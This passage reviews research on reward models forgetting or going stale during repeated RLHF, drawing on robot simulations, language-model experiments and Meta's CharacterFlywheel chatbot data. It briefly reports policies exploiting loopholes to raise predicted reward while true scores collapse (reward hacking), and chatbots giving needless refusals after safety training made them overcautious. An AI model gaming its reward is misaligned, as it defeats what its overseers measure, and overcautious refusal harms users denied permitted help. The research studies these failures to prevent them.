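Including the larger sets, fine-tuning came last in 11 of 12 cases, and FLoRA came first or tied for first in nine. The gap between them is much more convincing on the button task, where FLoRA scored 1,044 (±449) and fine-tuning scored 210, than on the drawer task, where their results overlap heavily. The table has no scores for the original reward models before adaptation, so it shows how the methods rank but not how much performance was lost.

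In these simulations the policies started from scratch, so they had no earlier skill to lose. The poor scores are therefore more likely due to the reward model than to forgetting in the policy.

FLoRA uses low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights $W_0$ of each hidden layer and trains only a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, $W_0$ contains 65,536 weights. Marta and colleagues used a rank of 16, so $B$ is 256 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 256, which gives 8,192 trainable weights. Because $B$ starts at zero, the reward model's outputs are unchanged at the start of training. Training fewer weights also makes the model less able to overfit the new comparisons.

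The correction can still change old judgements, because it applies to every input. On the Cheetah task, giving it more weight made the policy follow the new style better but do worse at the original task. Part of FLoRA's advantage can also come from learning less. With 200 comparisons on the drawer task, it followed the new style less closely than ordinary fine-tuning did, with an average style penalty of 94 against 18. With 400, FLoRA did better on both the style and the original task.

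The researchers also tested the policies on real robots. A four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side. It got within half a meter of its target in 10% of 20 trials after ordinary fine-tuning, 65% with FLoRA and 75% with SURF. But SURF triggered the robot's collision avoidance in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for FLoRA. In six trials with a real drawer, a robot arm pushed the drawer an average of 0.05 cm after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.58 cm with FLoRA, and neither method closed it completely.

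These experiments deliberately change the judge's goal once. In iterated RLHF, the goal can stay the same while the comparisons narrow because the policy improves, usually over several rounds. FLoRA therefore shows that a small, concentrated set of comparisons can damage a reward model, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary retraining causes such damage.

A reward model can also fail after fine-tuning because it didn't learn new preferences, rather than because it forgot old ones. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robot reward model first learned from demonstrations and then switched to comparisons. Its gradients collapsed to nearly zero at the switch, so its weights almost stopped changing and it couldn't learn the new preferences. A developer who looked only at the robot's performance might have mistaken this for forgetting.

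Forgetting can also go unnoticed when average accuracy is good. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to train world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. In one test, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 86.8% to 88.6%, but the model made a few mistakes on predictions it had previously got right. Choosing comparisons where the model was uncertain raised accuracy to 99.1%.

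### The case for narrow queries

When the number of comparisons is limited, it can help to ask only about the policy's current behavior. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied robots that learn under this limit. A common approach is to search the robot's whole history for pairs on which several reward models disagree. Hu and colleagues found that these pairs often show things the current policy no longer does. The answers may improve the reward model overall, but they don't help the policy with its current problem. For example, a robot that is struggling to pick up a block gains little from a judgement about something it did an hour ago.

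Their method instead draws pairs from recent attempts, only the last ten in most tasks. On a walking task with 100 comparisons, it reached an average score of 803, compared with 611 for SURF, 389 for PEBBLE, the standard method that both build on, and 949 for a policy trained on the true reward. The new method had the highest average of the three comparison-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and budget, although results varied a lot between runs.

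The method also changes how the policy trains and cuts the clips into shorter pieces, so narrow queries don't account for all of its gains. But adding only narrow queries to PEBBLE still improved performance considerably on three tasks. Performance fell when the researchers drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the robot's whole history.

They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose the reward model's average error on the current policy's behavior is at most $\epsilon$, and the policy's estimate of long-term reward adds an error of at most $\alpha$. The total error in estimated long-term reward is then at most

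$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 contributes at most 1. The bound covers only what the current policy does, so the reward model could be badly wrong about older behavior without violating it.

Hu and colleagues reported the policies' performance and how likely the current policy was to produce the clips in each query, but they didn't measure the reward model's accuracy on older behavior. Their method keeps every earlier comparison and continues to train the reward model on samples from the whole collection. The results therefore support asking new questions about current behavior, but not discarding the earlier comparisons.

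Some indirect evidence suggests that the reward model remained accurate on earlier behavior. The policy trains partly on stored experience from earlier in the run, which the reward model rescores after each update. Severe errors in those scores would therefore have affected the policy's training, but the policy still did well.

### When a new policy has to learn from scratch

Narrow comparisons are riskier if the reward model later has to train a new policy from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the researchers varied how much the policy trained between batches. With more training between batches, the policy improved faster, so more of the comparisons showed good running.

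With more training, the original policy ran better, as expected. But McKinney and colleagues also froze the final reward model and used it to train a new policy from random weights, and the longer the original policy had trained, the worse the new one was. In an example with 8 million training steps, most comparisons involved good running, while in an example with 1 million, the comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good. The researchers suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and so guided the untrained policy poorly.

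This is like restarting each round of RLHF from the original chatbot. The result isn't clear evidence of forgetting, because the method keeps its earlier comparisons and the reward model may never have seen enough bad running to judge it well. The researchers also found no similar decline in a small grid world, where a policy only has to reach one corner.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found a similar problem even though they kept every comparison, up to 6,800 per game. New policies trained on frozen reward models did much worse than the originals in three of nine games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new policies exploited loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their game scores collapsed. When new comparisons kept arriving, the judge could reject such tricks once they became common,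 and performance sometimes fell and then recovered. This resembles the cycle that theory predicts for forgotten faults, but the reward model may never have learned to reject these tricks in the first place.

This problem doesn't always occur. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on reward functions corrected with human preferences performed near-optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. Performance on glucose monitoring deteriorated, though, when the new policy trained for much longer than the original.

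### How far this applies to language models

A simulated judge makes forgetting unusually easy to measure. Its underlying preferences never change, so they can't explain a drop in a reward model's accuracy on a large set of old comparisons. Researchers can also generate more early clips and label them automatically, which would make an accuracy matrix easy to build. The main experiments here focused on policy performance instead, though FLoRA's EPIC distances are a partial exception.

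Lee and colleagues made their simulated judges imperfect by having them choose randomly some of the time, skip poor clips, or give more weight to the end of a clip. But each judge still relied on a known reward function, which for HalfCheetah is little more than forward speed minus a penalty for effort. People judge a chatbot's answers on many qualities at once, including rare faults such as invented citations, so a reward model trained on their judgments may have much more to forget.

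Other differences could make forgetting less severe in language models. FLoRA's reward models have roughly 150,000 weights and were trained only on comparisons. A language-model reward model is far larger and starts with what its base model learned from text, which could help it generalize from new comparisons to old faults.

Robot and chatbot policies also start at different levels of competence. A robot policy that begins with random movements goes through a lot of bad behavior, all of which the reward model has to score. A chatbot already writes competent text when RLHF begins, and a KL penalty usually keeps it fairly close to its starting point. Failures in training robots from scratch may therefore overstate the risk for a chatbot whose training continues from its previous version.

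In another of McKinney and colleagues' grid worlds, averaging five reward models prevented new policies from doing worse than the originals, but the researchers warn that this remedy may not work at a larger scale.

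## Language-model simulations of repeated retraining

A chatbot's answers have no equivalent of a game score, so researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labels the better output in each comparison used to train a smaller reward model, and later scores the policy. A gold model costs little to query and its preferences never change, so researchers can repeat the RLHF cycle many times under different settings.

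Wolf and colleagues ran the retraining cycle for four rounds, varying how they carried comparisons, reward models and policies over between rounds. They were studying overoptimisation rather than forgetting, but one part of the study comes close to isolating the effect of dropping old comparisons.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the preferred one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps, measuring the policy's gold score on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

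The policy overoptimised the reward model in the first round. The reward model had trained only on the original policy's responses, and a very weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.0001) let the policy move far away from them. The gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. The reward model had no earlier round to forget, so this failure was due to staleness.

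In later rounds, the researchers tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. The table shows what each provides in the fourth round. The last column is calculated from their settings of five passes over the data in batches of 32.

| Training data | From each of rounds 1–3 | From round 4 | Total | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 156 |
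| Fixed-size sample | 250 | 250 | 1,000 | about 156 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 625 |

For this test, the policy restarted from the original model in every round. All three methods kept the gold score positive at KL divergences where it had collapsed in the first round. Using the data from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using a fixed-size sample was only slightly better than using the latest round's data alone. The methods already ranked in this order in the second round. Most improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth.

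### What this says about forgetting

By the fourth round, the reward model trained on comparisons from every round had four times as much data as the others and took four times as many training steps. Earlier research had found that more data reduces overoptimisation even within a single round, so this model's success may not be due to keeping old comparisons in particular.

The fixed-size sample helps separate the effect of covering old outputs from the effect of having more data. It covers the same four rounds as the full dataset but is no larger than the latest round. If coverage were the main benefit, the sample's results should have been close to the full dataset's. They were much closer to the latest round's, so most of the full dataset's advantage probably came from its size.

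Old comparisons may be valuable despite the small gain that Wolf and colleagues found, because the sample that included them left out three quarters of the newest ones. Adding 750 old comparisons could improve the reward model's judgement of old outputs, while losing 750 new ones could worsen its judgement of current outputs, and the two effects could nearly cancel. A fairer test would keep all 1,000 new comparisons and add either 1,000 old ones or 1,000 more new ones. The small gain is also uncertain because the latest-only setting had four seeds instead of eight.

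A policy that restarts from the original model begins by writing the same kinds of responses as in the first round. In the fourth round, the latest-only reward model had trained on none of the first round's comparisons, yet it still guided the policy well early on, doing about as well as methods that also used the earlier reward models up to a KL divergence of about 50. This is some indirect evidence that whatever it failed to learn about the original policy's responses did little harm at this stage.

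Theory suggests that forgotten faults could also return in a cycle of relapse and recovery. Large relapses would make some later rounds worse than earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues instead found that policies restarted from the original model generally improved from round to round. A rare fault could still have returned without noticeably lowering the average gold score.

The paper and its appendices report gold scores, KL divergences and a measure of the difference between the small and gold reward models. They don't report each reward model's accuracy on comparisons from earlier rounds, which would measure forgetting directly. Testing each of the four reward models on held-out comparisons from each of the four rounds would have produced 16 accuracy figures, and the gold model could have supplied all the labels.

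The experiments instead used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can't replace that matrix. MMD rescales both models' scores to have the same average and spread, then compares the two distributions. The responses come from the policy in training, so a high value can reveal staleness but doesn't show what happened to judgements of earlier policies' outputs. MMD also ignores which response got which score. If the gold model gives three responses scores of −1, 0 and 1 and the small model gives them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical but the rankings are reversed. The latest-only method had consistently low MMD in the fourth round, which fits the idea that recent data help a reward model score recent outputs but doesn't rule out forgetting.

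Wolf and colleagues started every reward model afresh, so their experiments don't test whether a warm start overwrites earlier judgements. A warm-started model would begin the fourth round with what it had learned from the first three, and could therefore do better or worse than their latest-only model.

### Keeping the old reward models

Another way to preserve earlier judgements is to keep the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried three methods of combining all the reward models trained so far: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights to make a single new model.

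Combining reward models could protect an old judgement even if only one of them holds it. Suppose four reward models all give a civil reply a score of 0. The first gives an insulting reply −2, and the other three have never learned to penalise insults and give it 0. The average score for the insult is −0.5, which keeps a quarter of the original penalty, and the lowest score is −2, which keeps all of it. The effect of averaging the models' weights can't be calculated this simply, because a network's output doesn't usually change in proportion to its weights.

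Taking the lowest score can cause problems because scores from different reward models aren't directly comparable. One model's scores could all be 3 points lower than the others' for no good reason, and that model would then determine most of the results. Putting the scores on a common scale first would reduce this problem. Taking the lowest score can also preserve mistakes, such as an early model's low scores for a good style of answer that it had never seen.

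Averaging the scores or the weights of 70-million-parameter reward models gave no significant overall gain over using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a lot. By the fourth round, they performed nearly as well as one reward model trained on all the comparisons.

Adding the earlier reward models didn't help at the smaller size, which suggests that forgetting was not the latest model's main weakness. The earlier models judged later outputs poorly, so combining them mixed useful judgements of old outputs with poor judgements of new ones. Wolf and colleagues point out that earlier successes with ensembles and weight averaging used models trained on similar data, whereas the models in this experiment were trained on outputs from different policies. Larger reward models may generalise better beyond the round they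 were trained on, which would make their combined scores more reliable, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation separately.

Training on everything takes longer each round, while a score ensemble has to run every old reward model on every response during policy training. A weight average takes the same compute to run as a single model.

### Where each new policy starts

The policy's starting point made a large difference too. Besides restarting from the original model, Wolf and colleagues tried continuing from the previous policy and starting from a blend of weights:

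$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

Here $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}$ and $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$ are the policy's weights at the beginning and end of the previous round. Setting $\eta = 1$ continues from the previous policy, while a smaller value undoes part of its training.

Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable method. When the reward model was trained on fixed-size samples, policies that continued from the previous policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With the same sampling method, policies that restarted improved every round. Blending also produced steady average improvement, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover.

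The researchers attribute the falling gold score to falling entropy: the policy's word choices had become so predictable that it no longer explored better ones. The successful restarts support this explanation by showing that the sampling method alone doesn't cause the failure. A developer who saw only the gold score might instead blame the reward model for forgetting.

The reward model may still have contributed to the failures. A policy with low entropy often produces two nearly identical responses to an instruction, and comparisons this narrow could make later reward models worse. To separate the two causes, the researchers could have used the late reward models from these failed runs to train a fresh copy of the original policy. If the fresh policy did well, the old policy would be the cause.

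In theory, repeated retraining could eventually stop changing the reward model. An appendix to the paper describes this using performative stability, an idea from research on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable in this sense if retraining it on the outputs of a policy trained on its scores would give the same reward model again. Repeated retraining leads to a stable reward model under certain mathematical conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that policy training generally breaks this condition. Stability would prevent further forgetting but wouldn't restore judgements already lost.

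### Updating without new judgements

Collecting comparisons every round is expensive, so other researchers have tried to keep reward models current using existing labels. These methods mainly address staleness and differ in how they treat old comparisons.

Methods for reducing forgetting share a limit, which the earlier example of the long-winded chatbot illustrates. If the only labelled comparisons involve very short answers, no label shows that people prefer the shorter of two very long ones. A method could therefore prevent all forgetting and still reward the chatbot for rambling.

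#### Giving old comparisons different weights

Ackermann and colleagues call their version of importance weighting Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. It adjusts the influence of each original comparison as the policy changes. If $\pi_1$ is the original policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight of a comparison between chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c|x)\,\pi_i(y_r|x)}{\pi_1(y_c|x)\,\pi_1(y_r|x)}$$

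The reward model then minimises its usual loss with each comparison multiplied by $w$. If training cuts a chatbot's rate of insults from 20% to 1%, and all insulting replies become rarer in the same proportion, a comparison between an insulting and a civil reply gets a weight of $0.05 \times 1.24 = 0.06$, while one between two civil replies gets $1.24^2 = 1.53$. The comparison that teaches the reward model to reject insults then counts about 1/25 as much as the one between civil replies. Full importance weighting therefore mimics the narrowing of on-policy comparisons and could cause the same loss of old judgements.

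In the language-model experiments, though, the researchers flattened the weights almost completely. A response's probability is a product over all its tokens (words or parts of words), so raw weights can be enormous, and a few comparisons could dominate training. The paper's guarantee on the reward model's error also loosens in proportion to the largest weight. To prevent this, the researchers replaced $w$ with

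$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)w}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9,\quad \eta = 0.001$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so the final weight can't exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. The two weights in the example become 0.997 and 1.0004. Even a comparison that had become $10^{43}$ times less likely would keep a weight of about 0.9. The retrained reward model therefore still learned from nearly all the original comparisons at nearly full weight, which makes severe forgetting unlikely.

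The policies improved substantially. The table shows how often a larger gold reward model preferred their outputs to reference responses. Standard training uses one reward model throughout. The other columns show results after one or two retrainings of the reward model with adjusted weights, each followed by more policy training.

| Task | Policy | Standard | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
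| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages three seeds; the others come from single runs. In a further run with four retrainings, the summarisation policy reached 74.9%, barely more than the 74.4% it reached with three. Each retraining took about 52 minutes, compared with 169 minutes for each stage of policy training.

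The new weights explain at most part of the improvement. After each retraining, the method also changed the reference for the KL penalty from the original policy to the latest one. In a single-seed test, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing the reference while keeping the first reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Because the weights were so close to 1, retraining the reward model with equal weights would be a useful control, but the reported tests don't include it. A fresh reward model might have different errors from the old one, so a policy that had learned to exploit the old errors could improve even without reweighting.

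The paper doesn't report accuracy on the original comparisons after retraining. A small illustration in the paper, in which the policy chooses points on a plane, would have been a good place to check because it used the full weights and a reward model with only four hidden units, too few to fit every region well. Retraining made the model more accurate near the current policy, but the researchers measured accuracy only there.

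#### Combining old labels with new outputs

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, by Dou, Liu and colleagues, reports that a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses as the policy changes. The paper's method, MetaRM, tries to spread these scores out again while continuing to train on the original labeled comparisons at full weight.

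It starts by taking $k$ responses from the current policy to the same prompt (five in the experiments) and calculating how far apart their scores are:

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big)$$

A temporary step moves the reward model's weights $\theta$ in the direction that increases $J$. The method then calculates the usual loss $L$ on old comparisons at this temporary position, and uses the resulting gradient to update the original weights:

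$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')$$

For small steps, this is roughly the same as minimising $L + \eta\,\nabla L \cdot \nabla J$. The extra term favours weights at which learning from the old comparisons also separates the scores of new responses. Old judgements should be easier to protect because the actual update always comes from labelled comparisons.

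But $J$ rises when two scores move apart, whichever response is better, so MetaRM can widen the gap between scores without making the reward model rank the responses correctly. In the two-weight model of the long-winded chatbot, old comparisons never change the weight that applies only to the current policy's answers, so the reward model keeps rewarding length in those answers.

The method still produced better chatbots and summarisers. The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and each comparison covered 100 prompts. GPT-4 judged that the best policies beat standard RLHF by 54 wins to 15 on harmlessness, 65 to 5 on helpfulness and 62 to 31 on summaries, with the rest ties. The advantage over the original policy grew for three rounds on the two dialogue tests and four on summaries, then shrank. On harmlessness, the share of wins rose from 44% to 65% and 69%, then fell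 to 64%. A 5-point drop on 100 prompts could be chance, but GPT-4 and human judges both recorded drops of 4 to 8 points on all three tests.

Dou and colleagues also tested the reward model on held-out comparisons from the original dataset. In each of the first three rounds, its accuracy was similar to that of a reward model trained the ordinary way. This is closer to a test of forgetting than anything in the two studies above, and the result is encouraging, though expected when every update uses old labels. The figure stops at the third round, so it doesn't show whether the reward model had become less accurate by the time the dialogue policies got worse.

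*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) also combines old labels with unlabelled new outputs. Its method, DIAL, trains a reward model to represent old and new responses similarly, so that what it learned from the old labels carries over to the new responses. A second part of the network, the critic, learns to distinguish old responses from new ones. The reward model learns internal representations that make this harder, while the usual loss still trains it to separate preferred old responses from rejected ones.

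The researchers justify this with a bound on the error. If a reward model's scores can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance between responses, then

$$\text{error on new responses} \;\le\; \text{error on old responses} + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move the old responses to make their distribution match the new ones. The method tries to reduce both terms on the right. But the argument works only if the same qualities make a response better in both groups. If DIAL made the short and long chatbots' answers look alike, it would carry the old preference for length over to answers where people want less of it. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a similar danger, in which the model matches the two groups through a shortcut and transfers the wrong idea.

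One experiment tested DIAL during RLHF on XSTest, a set of questions that checks whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. After each training pass, the policy wrote one response to each of 227 prompts, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses without labels. Over three seeds, the policy learned faster and did better on held-out questions than with a fixed reward model. A larger language model checked whether each response complied or refused, so the measure of success didn't depend on the reward model used in training.

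DIAL keeps the old labelled comparisons in its training loss throughout adaptation, which discourages the model from forgetting them. Some forgetting is still possible, because hiding the difference between old and new responses can remove details that the old judgements relied on. The paper reports accuracy on new types of data, such as translated questions, but not on the old comparisons after adaptation.

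#### Freezing most of the reward model

R2M uses no old comparisons during its updates. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) freeze the language model at the core of the reward model and train only the final scoring layer and a small module that reads the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy calculates as it processes text. These states change as the policy learns, and the researchers found that they differ more between preferred and rejected responses than between responses with the same label.

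After each policy update, the method takes several responses to the same prompt and trains the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, with the highest labeled as the winner. An additional loss spreads out the scores within the group of responses. Because the labels come from the reward model's own scores, a confident mistake could produce training data that reinforces that mistake.

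The method still improved the policies. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark rose from 28.4% with a fixed reward model to 34.5%. On summaries, a smaller policy improved from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise cut the Llama policy's win rate to 25.4%, so the information in those states seems to help.

Huang and colleagues also tested the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons from UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the training prompts. The original reward model scored 72.3%. Adding the untrained module lowered this to 68.3% with a Qwen policy and 69.2% with Llama. Training on the current policy's outputs then raised the scores to 77.4% and 78.6%, both above the original score.

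That is good evidence against a general decline, but it doesn't quite test whether the model forgets earlier rounds, because the test set doesn't separate comparisons by the stage of training at which a policy would produce such responses. An overall gain of 5 points could also include losses on rare faults. The researchers froze the core model partly to protect its general knowledge, but the scoring layer still affects the score of every response, so a change that makes scoring more accurate for current outputs could make it less accurate for older ones.

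### What a gold reward model can't show

Wolf et al. and Ackermann et al. each used one fixed judge both to label the training comparisons and to measure success. Their simulations therefore leave out changes in human preferences, so old labels never go out of date. This favours methods that keep old labels.

A gold model that gives each response a single score never produces circular preferences, which most clearly support Munos and colleagues' view that a reward model needs complete retraining. Ackermann and colleagues' gold model also always chose the response with the higher score, however small the difference, whereas people often disagree when two responses are similarly good.

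The gold model can also be stale. It learned from a limited set of responses, and a policy may start to produce responses quite unlike them. If the gold model overrates these, the simulation will show an improvement where human judges would see a fault. Ackermann and colleagues partly addressed this concern by repeating their summarisation experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. Their method's win rate was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for standard training. This shows that the benefit doesn't depend on one gold model, but a single model again supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic error in its judgements would affect both.

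Small reward models may also have an unrealistically simple task, because they learn their preferences from a gold model, which is a network much like their own. If the gold model doesn't detect invented citations, for example, the small reward model never learns to reject them, so it has no such preference to forget.

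## Reports from deployed chat models

People, rather than a gold reward model, judge a deployed chatbot's responses, and their standards, the users' requests and the product itself can change from month to month. Companies publish little about how their reward models cope with these changes. Among papers from AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026, only one appears to report reward-model accuracy for each batch. In it, Nie and colleagues describe CharacterFlywheel, Meta's process for improving the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

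Meta built 15 versions of its chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024. The main aim was engagement, which Meta measured in week-long tests on randomly chosen users. Engagement breadth was how much of the test period the average user was active for, and engagement depth was how much the active users engaged. Meta could not train a model directly on either measure, so annotators picked the more engaging of two responses and a reward model learned from their choices. For static comparisons, annotators read an existing conversation and judged alternatives for its last response. For interactive comparisons, they chatted with a character themselves and judged its responses after every turn.

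### Accuracy on old and new batches

The table shows how four successive reward models performed on static comparisons. Each model is dated by the newest batch in its training data, and all the dates are in 2024.

| Reward model | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch | All data to 29 Dec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.652 |
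| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 | 0.720 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 | 0.746 |

As in the earlier accuracy matrix, forgetting would appear as falling numbers below the diagonal, and staleness as low numbers above it. The diagonal runs from 0.725 at the top left to 0.742 in the December column. In the first column, accuracy on the September batch falls from 0.725 to 0.715, then rises to 0.732 and 0.742. The last column is less useful for detecting forgetting. It rises partly because the earlier models had never seen the later batches, so it could rise even if the reward models were forgetting a little.

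Backward transfer, the average change on each earlier batch since a model first trained on it, comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,[(0.742-0.725)+(0.735-0.721)+(0.754-0.725)] = +0.020$$

For interactive comparisons, the average change in accuracy is about +0.014. Accuracy rose from 0.608 to 0.644 on the September batch and from 0.628 to 0.648 on the November batch, but fell from 0.644 to 0.631 on the October batch. The stricter measure of Chaudhry and colleagues, which compares the last model with the best earlier one, gives −0.010 for static comparisons and −0.002 for interactive ones. Positive values on this measure would mean forgetting, so there is no average forgetting by either measure.

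Some of the individual scores behind those averages fell slightly. On static comparisons, the October model did 0.010 worse than its predecessor on the September batch, and the December model did 0.008 worse than its predecessor on the October batch. The largest loss was on interactive comparisons, where accuracy on the October batch fell from 0.644 to 0.624 a month later and only partly recovered. The table doesn't include the number of test comparisons. If each batch had 1,000, an accuracy near 0.64 would have a standard error of about 0.015, so all of these drops could be chance.

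Above the diagonal, where the reward models were tested on batches they hadn't yet trained on, their accuracy was 55.5% to 61.9% for static comparisons and 50.0% to 54.6% for interactive ones. The September model was right on 50.3% of the interactive comparisons from October, less than four weeks later, which is about chance. Adding a new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by an average of 15 points for static comparisons and 13 for interactive ones. In this product, being out of date was a far bigger problem for the reward models than forgetting earlier preferences.

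The scores may be low partly because people disagree about what is engaging. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample from user traffic, and trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. On test pairs with unanimous labels, its accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 66.8% for a baseline that hadn't trained on this data. But on test pairs labelled by one annotator picked at random, both scored 59.0%.

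A loss of 4 points could go undetected in the same way. Nie and colleagues don't say whether the test labels behind the batch results came from one annotator or from several who agreed. If they came from one, the table might not show moderate forgetting on the comparisons where people have firm views.

In the experiment with three annotators, training barely changed accuracy on single-annotator labels, but in the main table it raised accuracy on a new batch by 12 to 17 points. A larger training set or cleaner labels could explain the difference, or the reward models may have learned things peculiar to each batch, such as its popular characters or its annotators' habits. The paper's discussion of the table doesn't explain how Meta divided each batch into training and test comparisons. If both sets included comparisons from the same conversation, the high scores on old batches would partly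 reflect memory of those conversations, which is less useful to a policy than general judgement.

### Training on everything collected so far

Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons available up to its date, so the December model's training data included the September comparisons and everything collected in between. The table therefore shows that a developer who keeps all the data can avoid forgetting, but not that a developer who discarded the old data would avoid it too.

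It also does not test whether further training overwrites old judgements. Nie and colleagues say they initialised their reward models from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's general-purpose language model, and trained them on the combined data. Each new model apparently learned the old batches afresh instead of starting from the previous reward model's weights.

Nie and colleagues attribute the good result to consistent annotation guidelines. Meta changed its instructions to annotators as little as it could, so labels from different months rarely contradicted each other. Contradictions would seriously hamper cumulative retraining. If annotators preferred playful replies in September and sober ones in December, in the same kinds of conversation, no reward model could fit both batches.

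Consistency can't be the whole explanation. In the earlier long-winded chatbot example, people's preferences didn't change, yet a reward model trained only on new comparisons still forgot the earlier ones. It seems more likely that consistent guidelines made the old data worth keeping, and that keeping it prevented the forgetting. Nie and colleagues didn't vary guideline consistency and data retention separately.

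Meta could have tested for forgetting by training one reward model on the December batch alone and another by continuing from the November model on the December batch, then testing both on the three older batches. The numbers above the diagonal give a rough idea of how the first model might have performed. The September model, which was trained without any December comparisons, scored 0.575 on them. If the gap is similar in the other direction, a model trained on December alone would score in the high fifties on September's comparisons, about 15 points below the model trained on everything. The gap might well be smaller, because older batches could contain cruder faults that a reward model can recognise without having trained on them.

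The comparisons also narrowed less than purely on-policy data would have. Meta got alternative responses from a fixed pool of policies or from rewrites produced with expert-written prompts. It pruned near-duplicate conversations, limited any one character to 3% of the sample, and kept opening turns to at least 10% of the conversations. Throughout the project, annotators also had to mark whether a response was a needless refusal or a stock phrase. These measures kept some old faults in the data after the policy had mostly stopped producing them.

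The table also starts late. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. If annotators had compared two independent replies from the current version, pairs with exactly one violation would have fallen from 39% of comparisons to 11%. Such a change could make a reward model forget, but most of it happened before the public launch. The table's first column dates from two months after that, so comparisons from those early versions have no column of their own. Meta presumably kept them in the training data, but a loss of accuracy on them wouldn't show up in the backward transfer figures above.

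### Faults that came back

In theory, a fault that the reward model has forgotten would return for a round or two and then fade as annotators reject it again. Several faults in CharacterFlywheel followed that pattern. Instruction violations fell to 17.9% in version 4, rose to 22.2% in version 5, and fell to 13.7% in version 6. Needless refusals in internal conversations peaked above 30% in versions 5 and 6 before settling near 20%. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12 and then fell.

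Nie and colleagues regard these recoveries as evidence that the process corrects itself when developers watch enough measures. They don't attribute any of the relapses to a reward model forgetting earlier preferences, and they explain some of them in other ways. Refusals rose because safety training had made the chatbot too cautious. Meta adjusted its annotation guidelines and data on emojis for versions 13 to 15. This deliberately changed what annotators should prefer, so any loss of accuracy on older comparisons that favored emojis would have been intended.

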